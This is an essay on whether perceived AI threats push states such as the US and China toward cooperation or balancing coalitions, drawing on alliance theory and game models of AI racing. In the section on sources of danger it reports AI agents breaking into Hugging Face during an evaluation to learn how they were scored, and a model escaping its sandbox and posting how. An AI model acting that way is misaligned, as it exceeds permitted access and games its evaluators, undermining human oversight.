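# Perceived AI threats: do they lead states to cooperate or to form balancing coalitions?

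## Two ways a state can see AI as a threat

Governments speak of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat in two senses. A *common threat* is a danger that would harm all the states involved and that none of them intends, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer control, or a terrorist attack that AI made easier to plan. A *rival-capability threat* comes from another state's possession or use of powerful AI. A common threat gives even enemies a reason to work together, while a rival's capability gives each state a reason to build up its own strength, look for allies and keep its technology to itself. Which response AI has produced depends mostly on the United States and China, the two leading developers of the technology.

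The question matters because much of the case for a global agreement on AI rests on the belief that shared danger leads states to coordinate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, holds a simple version of this belief. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying in Shanghai that "People cooperate when interests are aligned." Hinton reasoned that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly tell the others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) weighs the advantages and disadvantages of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. It argues that cooperation and international regulation become realistic if the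 leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. That condition is demanding, and the argument leaves out nations that understand the risks but fear a rival more.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes conference after conference at which experts agree on shared risks and sign declarations, after which their countries go back to competing. "Why can't even survival unite humanity?" Dong asks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington in September 2026. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both powers, but thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

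### Three sources of danger

The dangers in play have three sources: the technology itself, third parties such as criminals and terrorists, and a rival state.

The threat comes from the technology itself when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither OpenAI nor any government had ordered the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded the following month that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the case as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when doing so earns them a reward. OpenAI regained control, so the incident is a small example of what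 people fear and does not prove that a larger loss of control will occur.

The threat comes from third parties when a private group uses AI to do harm that once took a state's resources. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a few Californian programmers announced that, with AI's help, they had written a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. They said it could easily have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. The team did not release the worm, but a criminal gang with the same tool would have had no reason to hold back.

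When a state fears AI because of who holds it, it sees a rival state as the source of the threat. Also in September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China, and based his warning on "some countries" having them.

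One AI system can belong to all three categories, as Mythos shows. The technology itself appeared dangerous when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic disclosed that the model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, connected to the internet and posted details of how it did so. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) expects the same model to make cybercrime cheaper and so bring more targets within reach, of which banks are the most worrying. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, and wanted a Chinese equivalent. Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he has a commercial interest in the national effort he calls for.

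The two views overlap because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes this point about both cyber defence and biology. It is also not always clear who the user is. Martin describes a group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Anthropic's Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Washington could attribute that work to the group itself or to China, and Beijing could likewise attribute the work of programmers in California to the individuals or to the United States.

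### Why the source may count for more than the size

Two governments can agree on how dangerous AI is and still have reason to adopt opposite policies, depending on where they think the danger comes from. Suppose both accept a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, an estimate ABC News attributes to a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. A government that fears loss of control should want to help a rival make its AI safe, because it benefits if the rival succeeds. A government that fears the rival itself has reason to refuse, because the same help would strengthen an enemy. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) makes this contrast in its headline. Hostile countries both gain from early warning of an outbreak, but they do not share missile designs.

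People who fear the technology itself can recommend opposite policies, depending on how they see the rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead partly because AI might prove hard to control, and a lead could be used for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this relies on many assumptions, including that China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to lag behind. Fear of a rival can thus increase the shared danger from AI, since a race leaves less time for safety research and makes joint research harder.

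The size of the threat still matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the model, the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning safely, as it would if the result were human extinction. If the states perceive that harm as large enough relative to the winner's advantage, each pauses out of self-interest. A large enough danger could therefore override rivalry, but only if governments believe it comes from the technology and fear it more than defeat.

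Governments' beliefs about AI can be influenced. Dong answers the puzzle about survival by arguing that defining AI risk has become a competition. Americans talk of existential risk from frontier models, which puts Silicon Valley at the centre; Europeans talk of ethics and trustworthy AI; and China talks of safety as a global public good that a few nations should not monopolise. This is partly right, though the national positions have since blurred. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a framework that lists "loss of control" among the core risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger claim about the American side from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed nearly the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Even if he is right, China may feel compelled to race once the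 story takes hold, which might make it come true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he adds that stable agreements are unlikely without a shared understanding of the stakes.

### Alliances, blocs and cooperation

The words for what states do in response need some care, because people use several of them loosely.

An *alliance* is a formal agreement in which states take on security obligations to one another, most often to help a member under attack. A *coalition* is a looser arrangement in which states join forces for some purpose and may part once they have achieved it. In AI policy, a *bloc* is a group of states that coordinate with one another and exclude a rival, without necessarily promising to fight for one another.

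*Balancing* means acting to offset a threatening state. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. A Chinese programme to match Mythos would be internal balancing. *Bandwagoning* means siding with a strong or threatening state, as a small country might if it decided that depending on a powerful neighbour's AI was safer than resisting. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that balancing is much more common than bandwagoning, and that states balance against the most threatening state, which is not necessarily the strongest.

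*Cooperation* is broader than any of these. States cooperate when they adjust their behavior to one another so that each does better than it would alone, and even enemies can do this. A *risk-reduction measure* is a narrow form of cooperation, such as a hotline or an agreement to alert each other to incidents. It lowers the danger of an accident or a misreading without changing either side's capabilities.

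Cooperation and balancing therefore do not exclude each other. A state may have good reasons both to join a bloc against a rival and to sign a safety agreement with it. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of partners that coordinates on AI supply chains without China, and in September 2026 it also set up a channel with China for talks on AI's risks and benefits. Even an alliance does not prove that its members are friendly. Walt cites the historian Paul Schroeder, who observed that states sometimes ally with a power that threatens them, in a "pact of restraint".

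### What each view would lead one to expect

Cooperation and balancing can occur together, so one example of either is weak evidence of which motive dominates. It is more useful to ask what the whole record would look like if one motive dominated.

| What to look at | If the common threat dominates | If balancing dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Rivals belong to the same agreements | Membership tracks rivalry, and the rival stays outside |
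| Content | Limits that cost the signatories something, such as slower development or foreign inspection | Denial of technology to the rival, such as chips or access to models |
| Timing | Agreements follow alarming incidents | New groups and controls follow a rival's advances |
| National effort | Governments restrain their own programmes, or pool work on safety | National programmes grow |

Limits that make a state give something up are the hardest of these signs to fake. A non-binding declaration is consistent with either view, because a state that is racing hard loses nothing by signing it. Shared membership is weak evidence for the same reason, unless the members give something up.

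Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that a well-handled crisis could produce new institutions and cross-border rapid response, and the common-threat view depends on something like this happening. But an incident alone does not show where the threat comes from. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told AFP that "warning shots" had helped push AI up the Chinese government's list of priorities. AFP also reports that Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, saw a growing urgency to work together, alongside a Chinese worry that "security" might become a tool to restrict the country's development. The same alarm can lead to both a hotline and a larger national programme in the same month, so one has to check which of them gets funded.

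A national AI programme is weak evidence by itself that a state feels threatened by a rival. According to Tse, Beijing sees AI as more like electricity or the automobile, and a government with that view would spend heavily on AI even without a rival. Denying technology to a rival is better evidence, since the state that does so usually loses sales. However, Rendall and colleagues take Washington's decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China, under conditions, as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

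### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none was designed to answer it. Alliance theory makes clear predictions, but it was developed to explain threats from states and barely covers dangers that don't come from a state. Historical data on alliances are plentiful, but the findings depend on definitions. For example, Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt counts as bandwagoning only the cases where a state gives in to a threat. Schweller argues that bandwagoning is far more widespread if one also counts states that join the stronger side for gain.

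Formal models make their reasoning explicit, but their conclusions depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that only two states matter. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper and the two others against racing, so the three papers' conclusions are not independent.

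Past cases of rivals facing a shared danger show what real governments did, but there are few of them. They are also only loosely comparable to AI, because inspectors could count missiles but nobody has a good way to measure AI capability. Experiments can isolate the effect of a shared danger, which historical cases never do, but their subjects are mostly individuals or small groups playing for small stakes without military advisers.

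Surveys measure perception directly, but usually among people who do not make the decisions. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, while Trump said in September 2026 that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Official statements come from the people who decide, but a government gives up little by making them, and they are often aimed at the rival. Agreements, controls and budgets are better evidence because governments have to give something up for them, but the record on AI covers only a few years, and a government's motives for any one of them are usually mixed.

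## What alliance theory predicts

Alliance theory starts from the fact that no government stands above states. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), called this *anarchy* and argued that it makes every state responsible for its own survival. When one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others have reason to worry even if it has done nothing hostile. If they respond by looking for allies, they should join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one could turn on its members after winning. Waltz expected balances of power to form repeatedly, whether or not any government intended to create them.

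Read literally, Waltz's balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will align against whoever leads in AI, and the United States leads. Yet most of the Western and Asian governments that took sides over advanced technology in recent years took America's side. Stephen Walt's *balance-of-threat theory*, which holds that states balance against the most threatening state, can explain this. In his account, a threat depends not only on a state's power but also on its nearness, its ability to attack, and its intentions as others perceive them. Schweller, though a critic, grants that Walt's theory explains, as Waltz's does not, why the coalitions that won the two world wars were much larger than they needed to be to match the other side's strength.

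Walt also argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that siding with the dangerous state is usually unwise, because allying with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". A government choosing whose AI to depend on faces the same problem, since a supplier can cut off access to models or chips.

In 1947 Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, warned that if Greece fell to the Soviet Union, Turkey, Italy and France might follow. He assumed that states side with the winner. If Walt is right, they more often ally against it, and a great power can tolerate losing a few contests in distant places. The argument that the world will run on whichever country's AI spreads first rests on Acheson's assumption.

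### Walt's four factors and AI

Walt did not weight the four factors. He thought all of them would probably play some part, and that nobody could tell in advance which would matter most in a given case. This makes the theory flexible but hard to refute, so it helps to consider the factors separately.

*Aggregate power* means a state's total resources, which for AI include computing power, chip factories, skilled researchers and money. A state can lead on one measure and trail on another. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) reports that China produced about 40% of the world's AI publications from 2010 to 2021, against 10% for the United States, but lagged far behind in AI talent and chipmaking equipment. A rival may not need to lead to be frightening. The paper quotes 2018 testimony to Congress that Chinese technology need not equal America's if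 it is good enough to make American capabilities ineffective. On that view, a lead of some months gives little reassurance. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and the more easily a government can direct its companies, the more other states will count the companies' strength as the government's.

*Proximity* mattered to Walt because armies lose strength with distance. Cyberattacks do not, but geography still affects technological threats, and Papageorgiou and colleagues go too far in concluding that it has become obsolete as a source of them. Chip factories have fixed locations, and the world worries about its supply of advanced chips largely because Taiwan, which makes most of them, is so close to China. Neighbours have also reacted more sharply than distant states. India banned the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat outright in 2020, weeks after soldiers died in a clash on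 the Chinese border, while most Western governments that acted against TikTok only removed it from official devices. If distance had stopped mattering, the United States would lose its old advantage as a protector of being an ocean away from most of the states it protects, and its AI should alarm Brazil about as much as China's does.

*Offensive power* is the ability to threaten another state's sovereignty or territory without unacceptable losses. Papageorgiou and colleagues look for it in China's military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. AI adds to offensive power if attackers can find software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But AI also speeds up repairs, and which side gains more may depend on how quickly a country's banks and power companies install updates.

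*Perceived intentions* are the hardest of the four to apply, and Walt thought they were especially likely to decide whom states ally with. Observers can learn much less about intentions from a general-purpose model than from tanks massed at a border, because a laboratory may train the same model whether its government plans to sell it, defend with it or attack with it. Papageorgiou and colleagues use covert operations as their evidence of intent, including 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage between 2000 and 2023. These cases are better evidence of how China treats other countries' secrets than of what it would do with a lead in AI. The study has no matching count for the United States, which also spies. When a technology reveals so little about intentions, governments will probably rely on what they already believe about its owner. If so, AI should strengthen existing alignments more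 often than it creates new ones.

### Dangers with no state behind them

Each of the four factors in Walt's balance-of-threat theory describes a state, and Walt defined an alliance as an arrangement between sovereign states. An AI system that has escaped its operators has no territory, and perhaps no intentions that anyone would recognise. The theory therefore does not predict whether states will cooperate when the danger comes from the technology itself. It gives grounds for pessimism about cooperation on loss of control only if governments mainly fear one another.

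Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane addressed a similar gap in a 1999 essay included in Keohane (2002), *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*. They distinguished a threat, which requires another actor with the ability and the intention to do harm, from a risk, which does not. An alliance against a threat has to leave the enemy out, while an institution for managing a risk works better if it includes everyone who can cause the harm.

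Walt's theory could perhaps be extended to loss of control by treating a state's carelessness as a kind of hostility. Suppose a government means no harm but lets its laboratories train very powerful systems with poor safeguards. Other countries could suffer from its mistakes, so they might judge it by something like Walt's factors, asking how large its programme is, how much damage an escaped system could do and, in place of aggressive intentions, how little it cares about the risk to others. The theory would then predict a balancing coalition against the careless state, perhaps one that denied it chips or threatened its data centres.

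Alliance theory fits AI threats imperfectly, though. A state can offset a rival's army by building its own, but a second AI programme does not prevent accidents in the first and may cause more. A second programme might help if a well-behaved AI could defend against a runaway one, but nobody has shown this. Help with safety can also correct another state's carelessness, but not its hostility.

Another way is to drop the assumption that threats come from other states. Steven David did this in his work on Third World alliances, which Schweller summarises. David argued that leaders balance against whatever most endangers their hold on power, including enemies at home, and will appease a less dangerous foreign adversary to do so. He called this *omnibalancing* and used it to explain Egypt's turn to the United States in the 1970s and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union. An AI system slipping out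 of its makers' control would be a domestic threat of this kind. An American or Chinese leader who saw such a system as a greater threat than the other country would have reason to come to terms with that country.

Of the ideas in alliance theory, David's comes closest to supporting the hope that a common threat will unite rivals. But the leaders it describes were trying to save their own rule from threats they considered urgent. A government that feels firmly in control of its AI companies will not believe its rule is in urgent danger, whatever its scientists say about the long run.

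### Why a threatened state may not join a coalition

Even when the threat is clearly another state, a balancing coalition is only one possible response. Besides disputing Walt's definitions, Schweller objects that Walt studied only states that already faced a serious external threat. Schweller borrows Arnold Wolfers's observation that people in a burning house run for the exits, which tells us little about where they would go on an ordinary day.

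States that face no threat also choose sides, often for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940, and Stalin joined the war against Japan in 1945, mainly for a share of the spoils. In AI, the gains would be chips, data centres and investment. A government that fears no one might still accept an American or Chinese technology package to get them. Papageorgiou and colleagues count more than 60 countries that use Chinese AI surveillance technology, and most of those purchases are hard to describe as balancing. However, Walt studied superpower aid to the Middle East and found that aid by itself did relatively little to win allies.

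A state may also agree that a threat is real but leave others to deal with it, which political scientists call *buck-passing*. The opposite is *chain-ganging*, in which a state ties itself so closely to an ally that it follows the ally into war. Waltz thought that a world of several great powers was prone to both errors. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that a theory that allows either choice cannot predict what a particular state will do. They add a variable, which is whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, so none could risk letting an ally fall. In the 1930s they expected defenders to hold out, so Britain and France each hoped that someone else would bear the burden of stopping Hitler. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders misjudged the military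 balance both times.

Beliefs about AI could work in the same way. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest should ally closely with the leader it prefers without delay. One that expects AI capabilities to spread quickly can leave Washington to restrain China while it keeps trading with both. Waltz argued that two superpowers cannot pass the buck to smaller allies, because no smaller ally can hold back the other superpower alone. His argument does not cover a threat both superpowers share, such as losing control of AI. Research on keeping AI under control would protect everyone, so each superpower may be tempted to let the other pay for it.

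In 1984, Glenn Snyder identified two fears that allies have about each other. *Abandonment* means that an ally fails to help when needed, and *entrapment* means that an ally drags the state into a quarrel over the ally's own interests. Moving closer to the ally eases the fear of abandonment but makes entrapment more likely. A state that relies on American models and also sells to China has reason to fear both. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, agreed with the United States in January 2023 to withhold some advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Papageorgiou and colleagues note that China could still buy older versions. A state with both fears might well choose such a compromise, although a wish to keep selling machines explains it about equally well.

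Great powers may not usually balance through alliances. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) found that over the past two centuries they typically avoided doing so, and instead consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. A state controls its own weapons but risks being deserted by its allies. If this pattern holds, Washington and Beijing will respond to each other mainly with large national programmes and imitation, such as the Chinese equivalent of Mythos that Zhou Hongyi called for. A lack of new alliances would then not mean that their rivalry had faded. However, the chip industry may weaken the pattern. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has around 90% of the market for advanced processors. A superpower that relies on foreign factories for its best chips needs its partners more than Waltz's superpowers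 did.

Finally, a state can tie itself to a rival it fears. Patricia Weitsman called this *tethering* in *Dangerous Alliances* (2004). Two states that threaten each other sign an agreement so that each can watch the other and limit its freedom to act. Austria-Hungary and Russia, rivals in the Balkans, did so in the Three Emperors' League with Germany in the late nineteenth century. Weitsman argued that states tether when the threat is moderate, balance when it is high, and give in when it is so great that resistance looks hopeless.

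Tethering makes an AI agreement between the United States and China harder to interpret. The two governments might sign because they both fear the technology, or because each wants to monitor the other. Joint work on controlling AI would suggest fear of the technology, especially if it continued after relations improved. An agreement that only let each side learn about the other's programme would look more like tethering.

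### The security dilemma and the institutionalist reply

Rivalry can grow even when neither side wants more than safety. Robert Jervis described this problem, the *security dilemma*, in a 1978 article. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the reason and arms in turn, and both may end up less safe than before. According to a 1903 British army memo that Jervis quoted, a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan would give Britain a defensive advantage if Britain alone built one, but would give Russia an offensive advantage if Russia alone built one.

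According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI used for hacking meets the second condition almost perfectly, since the same model finds flaws for both attackers and defenders. Whether attack has the advantage depends, as offensive power does, on how fast people repair the flaws.

Waltz and his followers, usually called realists, conclude that states will mostly compete. Institutionalists such as Keohane also assume that states are self-interested and have no common government, but they expect more cooperation. Keohane argues that rivals often have interests in common and fail to act on them because each doubts that the other will keep a bargain. International institutions can help by making rules easier to agree on, monitor and enforce, by supplying information and by making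 promises more credible. States keep their word largely because others will retaliate if they do not, and because a reputation for cheating would harm them.

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes a well-known tournament in which people submitted computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied whatever its opponent had last done. Self-interested players can sustain cooperation in this way if they expect to meet again and can see what the other did.

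Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A government may be able to hide a training run among ordinary data centre work. If leaders believe that one side will soon win permanently, they have less reason to fear later retaliation. Realists add that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit more.

Arthur Stein, another institutionalist, distinguished two situations in 1982. States have a *common aversion* when all of them want to avoid the same outcome and only need to agree on how, as drivers do when they settle on one side of the road. Once they have agreed, nobody gains by cheating. They face a *dilemma of common interests* when each would like the others to hold back while it goes ahead, so an agreement needs monitoring. Hinton argues that countries will gladly share a way of preventing an AI takeover, which treats loss of control as a common aversion. That seems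 right for the takeover itself, but the steps towards it look more like a dilemma of common interests, because a state that keeps training bigger models may gain a great deal if nothing goes wrong. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals will cooperate is about which of these two situations leaders think they are in.

Qi Haotian (2025), a political scientist at Peking University, reaches a related conclusion in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") by classifying AI risks according to how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. Where a risk is serious and easy to identify, Qi expects states to cooperate in a limited, defensive way even without trust, through high-level contacts, shared information and joint emergency procedures. Where it is serious and hard to identify, Qi expects each state to strengthen its own defences, restrict technology and look for partners against its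 rival. Qi supports the scheme with cases chosen to illustrate each type, so it remains a hypothesis.

Testing can reveal software faults and data leaks, but unexpected interactions between complex systems are harder to identify. Loss of control is more like these interactions. On Qi's account, a danger of this kind could push rivals apart because neither can measure it. If so, better tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems would do more for cooperation than stronger warnings.

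### The study of balancing against China

Most applications of alliance theory to technology concern rivalry between states. Papageorgiou and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to apply all four of Walt's factors. They describe it as a *plausibility probe*, a preliminary check on whether a theory fits a subject well enough to justify a full test. They collected statistics such as market shares and patents, along with government decisions from 2017 to 2023, covering AI, semiconductors, 5G mobile networks, quantum computing and other emerging technologies. They used the four factors to argue that China is a threat, then sorted the responses of Western states and their partners into three grades.

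| Intensity | Form of balancing | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Diplomatic and policy coordination | EU-US Trade and Technology Council |
| Moderate | Bans and export controls | Restrictions on Huawei, TikTok and semiconductors |
| High | Alignments that exclude or target China | AUKUS (Australia, Britain, United States); the Quad (Australia, India, Japan, United States) |

They found examples at every level and concluded that a coalition against China was gradually forming. They also judged that Walt's theory fits better than Waltz's, because these states were balancing against China even though the United States was still stronger.

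The study shows that many governments moved against Chinese technology in the same few years, but its explanation for this is less well supported. Most of these states were already American allies, as the three researchers acknowledge, so the new measures may only have extended existing commitments. They respond that some arrangements, such as Germany's agreement with TSMC on a chip factory, do not involve Washington. But Germany might have wanted a chip factory for many reasons.

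American pressure poses a bigger problem. The study describes an aggressive American campaign to persuade European governments to ban Chinese suppliers, and it counts acceptance of American recommendations as balancing. But Waltz defines joining the stronger side as bandwagoning, so a ban on Huawei could count as balancing against China or bandwagoning with the United States, and the study has no way to separate the two. The sample makes this worse because a theory about which side states choose needs cases from both sides, and the study leaves states friendly to China, such as Russia and Pakistan, for later research.

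The study also infers fear of China from China's capabilities and conduct, along with some official statements, and does not compare this fear with fear of the technology. Its results therefore apply only to the threat posed by a rival's capabilities.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), John Vasquez charged that realists kept adding propositions to explain away the failures of balancing theory and would not specify what evidence would refute it. Research on AI faces the same problem, because a determined theorist could fit any AI policy to some concept such as buck-passing, tethering or bandwagoning. *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)* (Korolev 2024) offers a partial remedy by assigning power, threat and interest to different stages of an alignment. For AI, it helps to write down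 beforehand what each account predicts and what would count against it.

| Account | Prediction about AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | States align against the leader in AI, whoever it is | States with a free choice keep joining the leader |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | States align against the power they find most threatening, and shift when its conduct changes | Alignments stay put after a power becomes much more or less aggressive |
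| Internal balancing (Parent and Rosato) | The two leaders build and copy, and treat allies as secondary | A leader able to keep up lets its rival pull ahead |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | Unthreatened states go where the chips and investment are | Such states turn down the better offer |
| Buck-passing (Christensen and Snyder) | States that expect defence to prevail leave the costs to others | They volunteer for large costs |
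| Tethering (Weitsman) | Rivals sign agreements that let them watch and restrain each other | Rivals share safety methods freely and ask for no oversight in return |
| Institutionalism (Keohane) | Rivals cooperate where interests overlap and cheating is visible | They refuse such deals even when checking is easy |

States outside both camps provide the fairest test of the first two rows. An American ally that bans Chinese equipment may be obeying Washington, honouring an old treaty or acting on its own fears. When a country has offers from both powers and an alliance with neither, its choice shows more clearly which power it fears, or whether it is simply taking the better deal.

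## Game models of racing and restraint

Arthur Stein took his concepts of common aversions and dilemmas of common interests from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Building a game model requires specifying how bad a shared danger must be, compared with which other outcomes, before a self-interested state would hold back. In the simplest model, two states choose once, simultaneously, between racing to build powerful AI and holding back.

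If two states play the *prisoner's dilemma* from Axelrod's tournament only once, both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. Trust does not help, because each state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. In a *trust dilemma*, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. In a game of *harmony*, each state does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty.

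Many arguments for racing assume a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this reasoning. In the essay's account, the reasoning is roughly that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

### A worked example

In this example with illustrative numbers, two states each get 0 if both hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, they are evenly matched, so each gets 0 on average. Each state also loses 100 in a catastrophe, which has probability *r* if one state races and *q* if both do. The expected payoff is therefore 10 − 100*r* for racing alone, −10 − 100*r* for holding back while the rival races, and −100*q* for each state if both race.

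| *r* | *q* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 8 | −12 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | −2 | −22 | −20 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 | −2 | −22 | −30 | Harmony |

When the danger is small, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, getting 8 instead of 0 if the rival is cautious and −5 instead of −12 if the rival races. At risks of 12% and 20%, a state no longer gains by racing alone, but it still does slightly better to race if its rival does. When a race between two states carries a 30% risk, a state does better to stay out even if its rival races.

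Two conditions produce these results. Restraint is the best answer to restraint if 0 > 10 − 100*r*, which means *r* > 0.10. Restraint is the best answer to racing if −10 − 100*r* > −100*q*, which means *q* − *r* > 0.10. The difference *q* − *r* is the danger a state adds by joining a race already under way. A government that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway therefore gains little by staying out, however frightened it is.

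Racing can become more dangerous without the game ever becoming a trust dilemma. If the risk is 0.02 when one state races (*r*) and 0.20 when both do (*q*), racing alone is fairly safe but racing together is not, so each state wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this *chicken*, and the state that commits to racing first has the advantage.

A state also needs less trust in its rival when the danger is greater. With *r* at 0.12 and *q* at 0.20, holding back is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If both probabilities are three percentage points higher, a 29% chance is enough.

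### When the two states disagree about the danger

So far both states have agreed on the numbers. Suppose they still agree that a second racer adds 8 points to the risk, but the first state puts *r* at 12% and the second puts it at 8%. The second state races whatever the first does, because it expects to gain 2 by racing alone and to lose 16 instead of 18 by joining a race. The first state would hold back if the second did, but it can see that the second will race, so it races too and expects to lose 20 instead of 22. A disagreement of four percentage points therefore leads to a race that both states consider worse than mutual restraint.

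Two states can race even when they agree about the risk. If both put it at 12% but each thinks the other puts it at 8%, both race. Showing each other how worried they are would then help. But an unworried government also has a reason to sound worried, because it does best when its rival holds back. In the example, the state that puts the risk at 8% gets 2 if it frightens its rival into stopping and −16 if it doesn't, so a suspicious rival will discount what it says.

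### Does a greater danger stop a race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence puts the United States and China in a trust dilemma. They start from two premises of the case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both premises hold, a state about to lose the race might attack the leader's data centres or steal its models. A system able to defeat every army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and progress towards it would probably be very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, a handful of people would hold enormous power in their own country. The paper concludes that each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

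Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their payoffs for one state racing alone appear to be swapped. The table gives the racer 0 and the cautious state 2, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does and contradict their text. With those two values corrected, the game is a trust dilemma, and a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

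That low bar depends on payoffs that they assert rather than derive. They say that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. But in the worked example, a 2% chance of losing ten times the prize still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, so a non-negligible chance is not always enough. They also describe a counterexample in which Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it builds.

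Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, model a race between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A* and the other receives *B*. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. For example, if *A* were 100, *B* were 20 and *x* were 25%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if *c* were below 20 and a trust dilemma if *c* were above 20.

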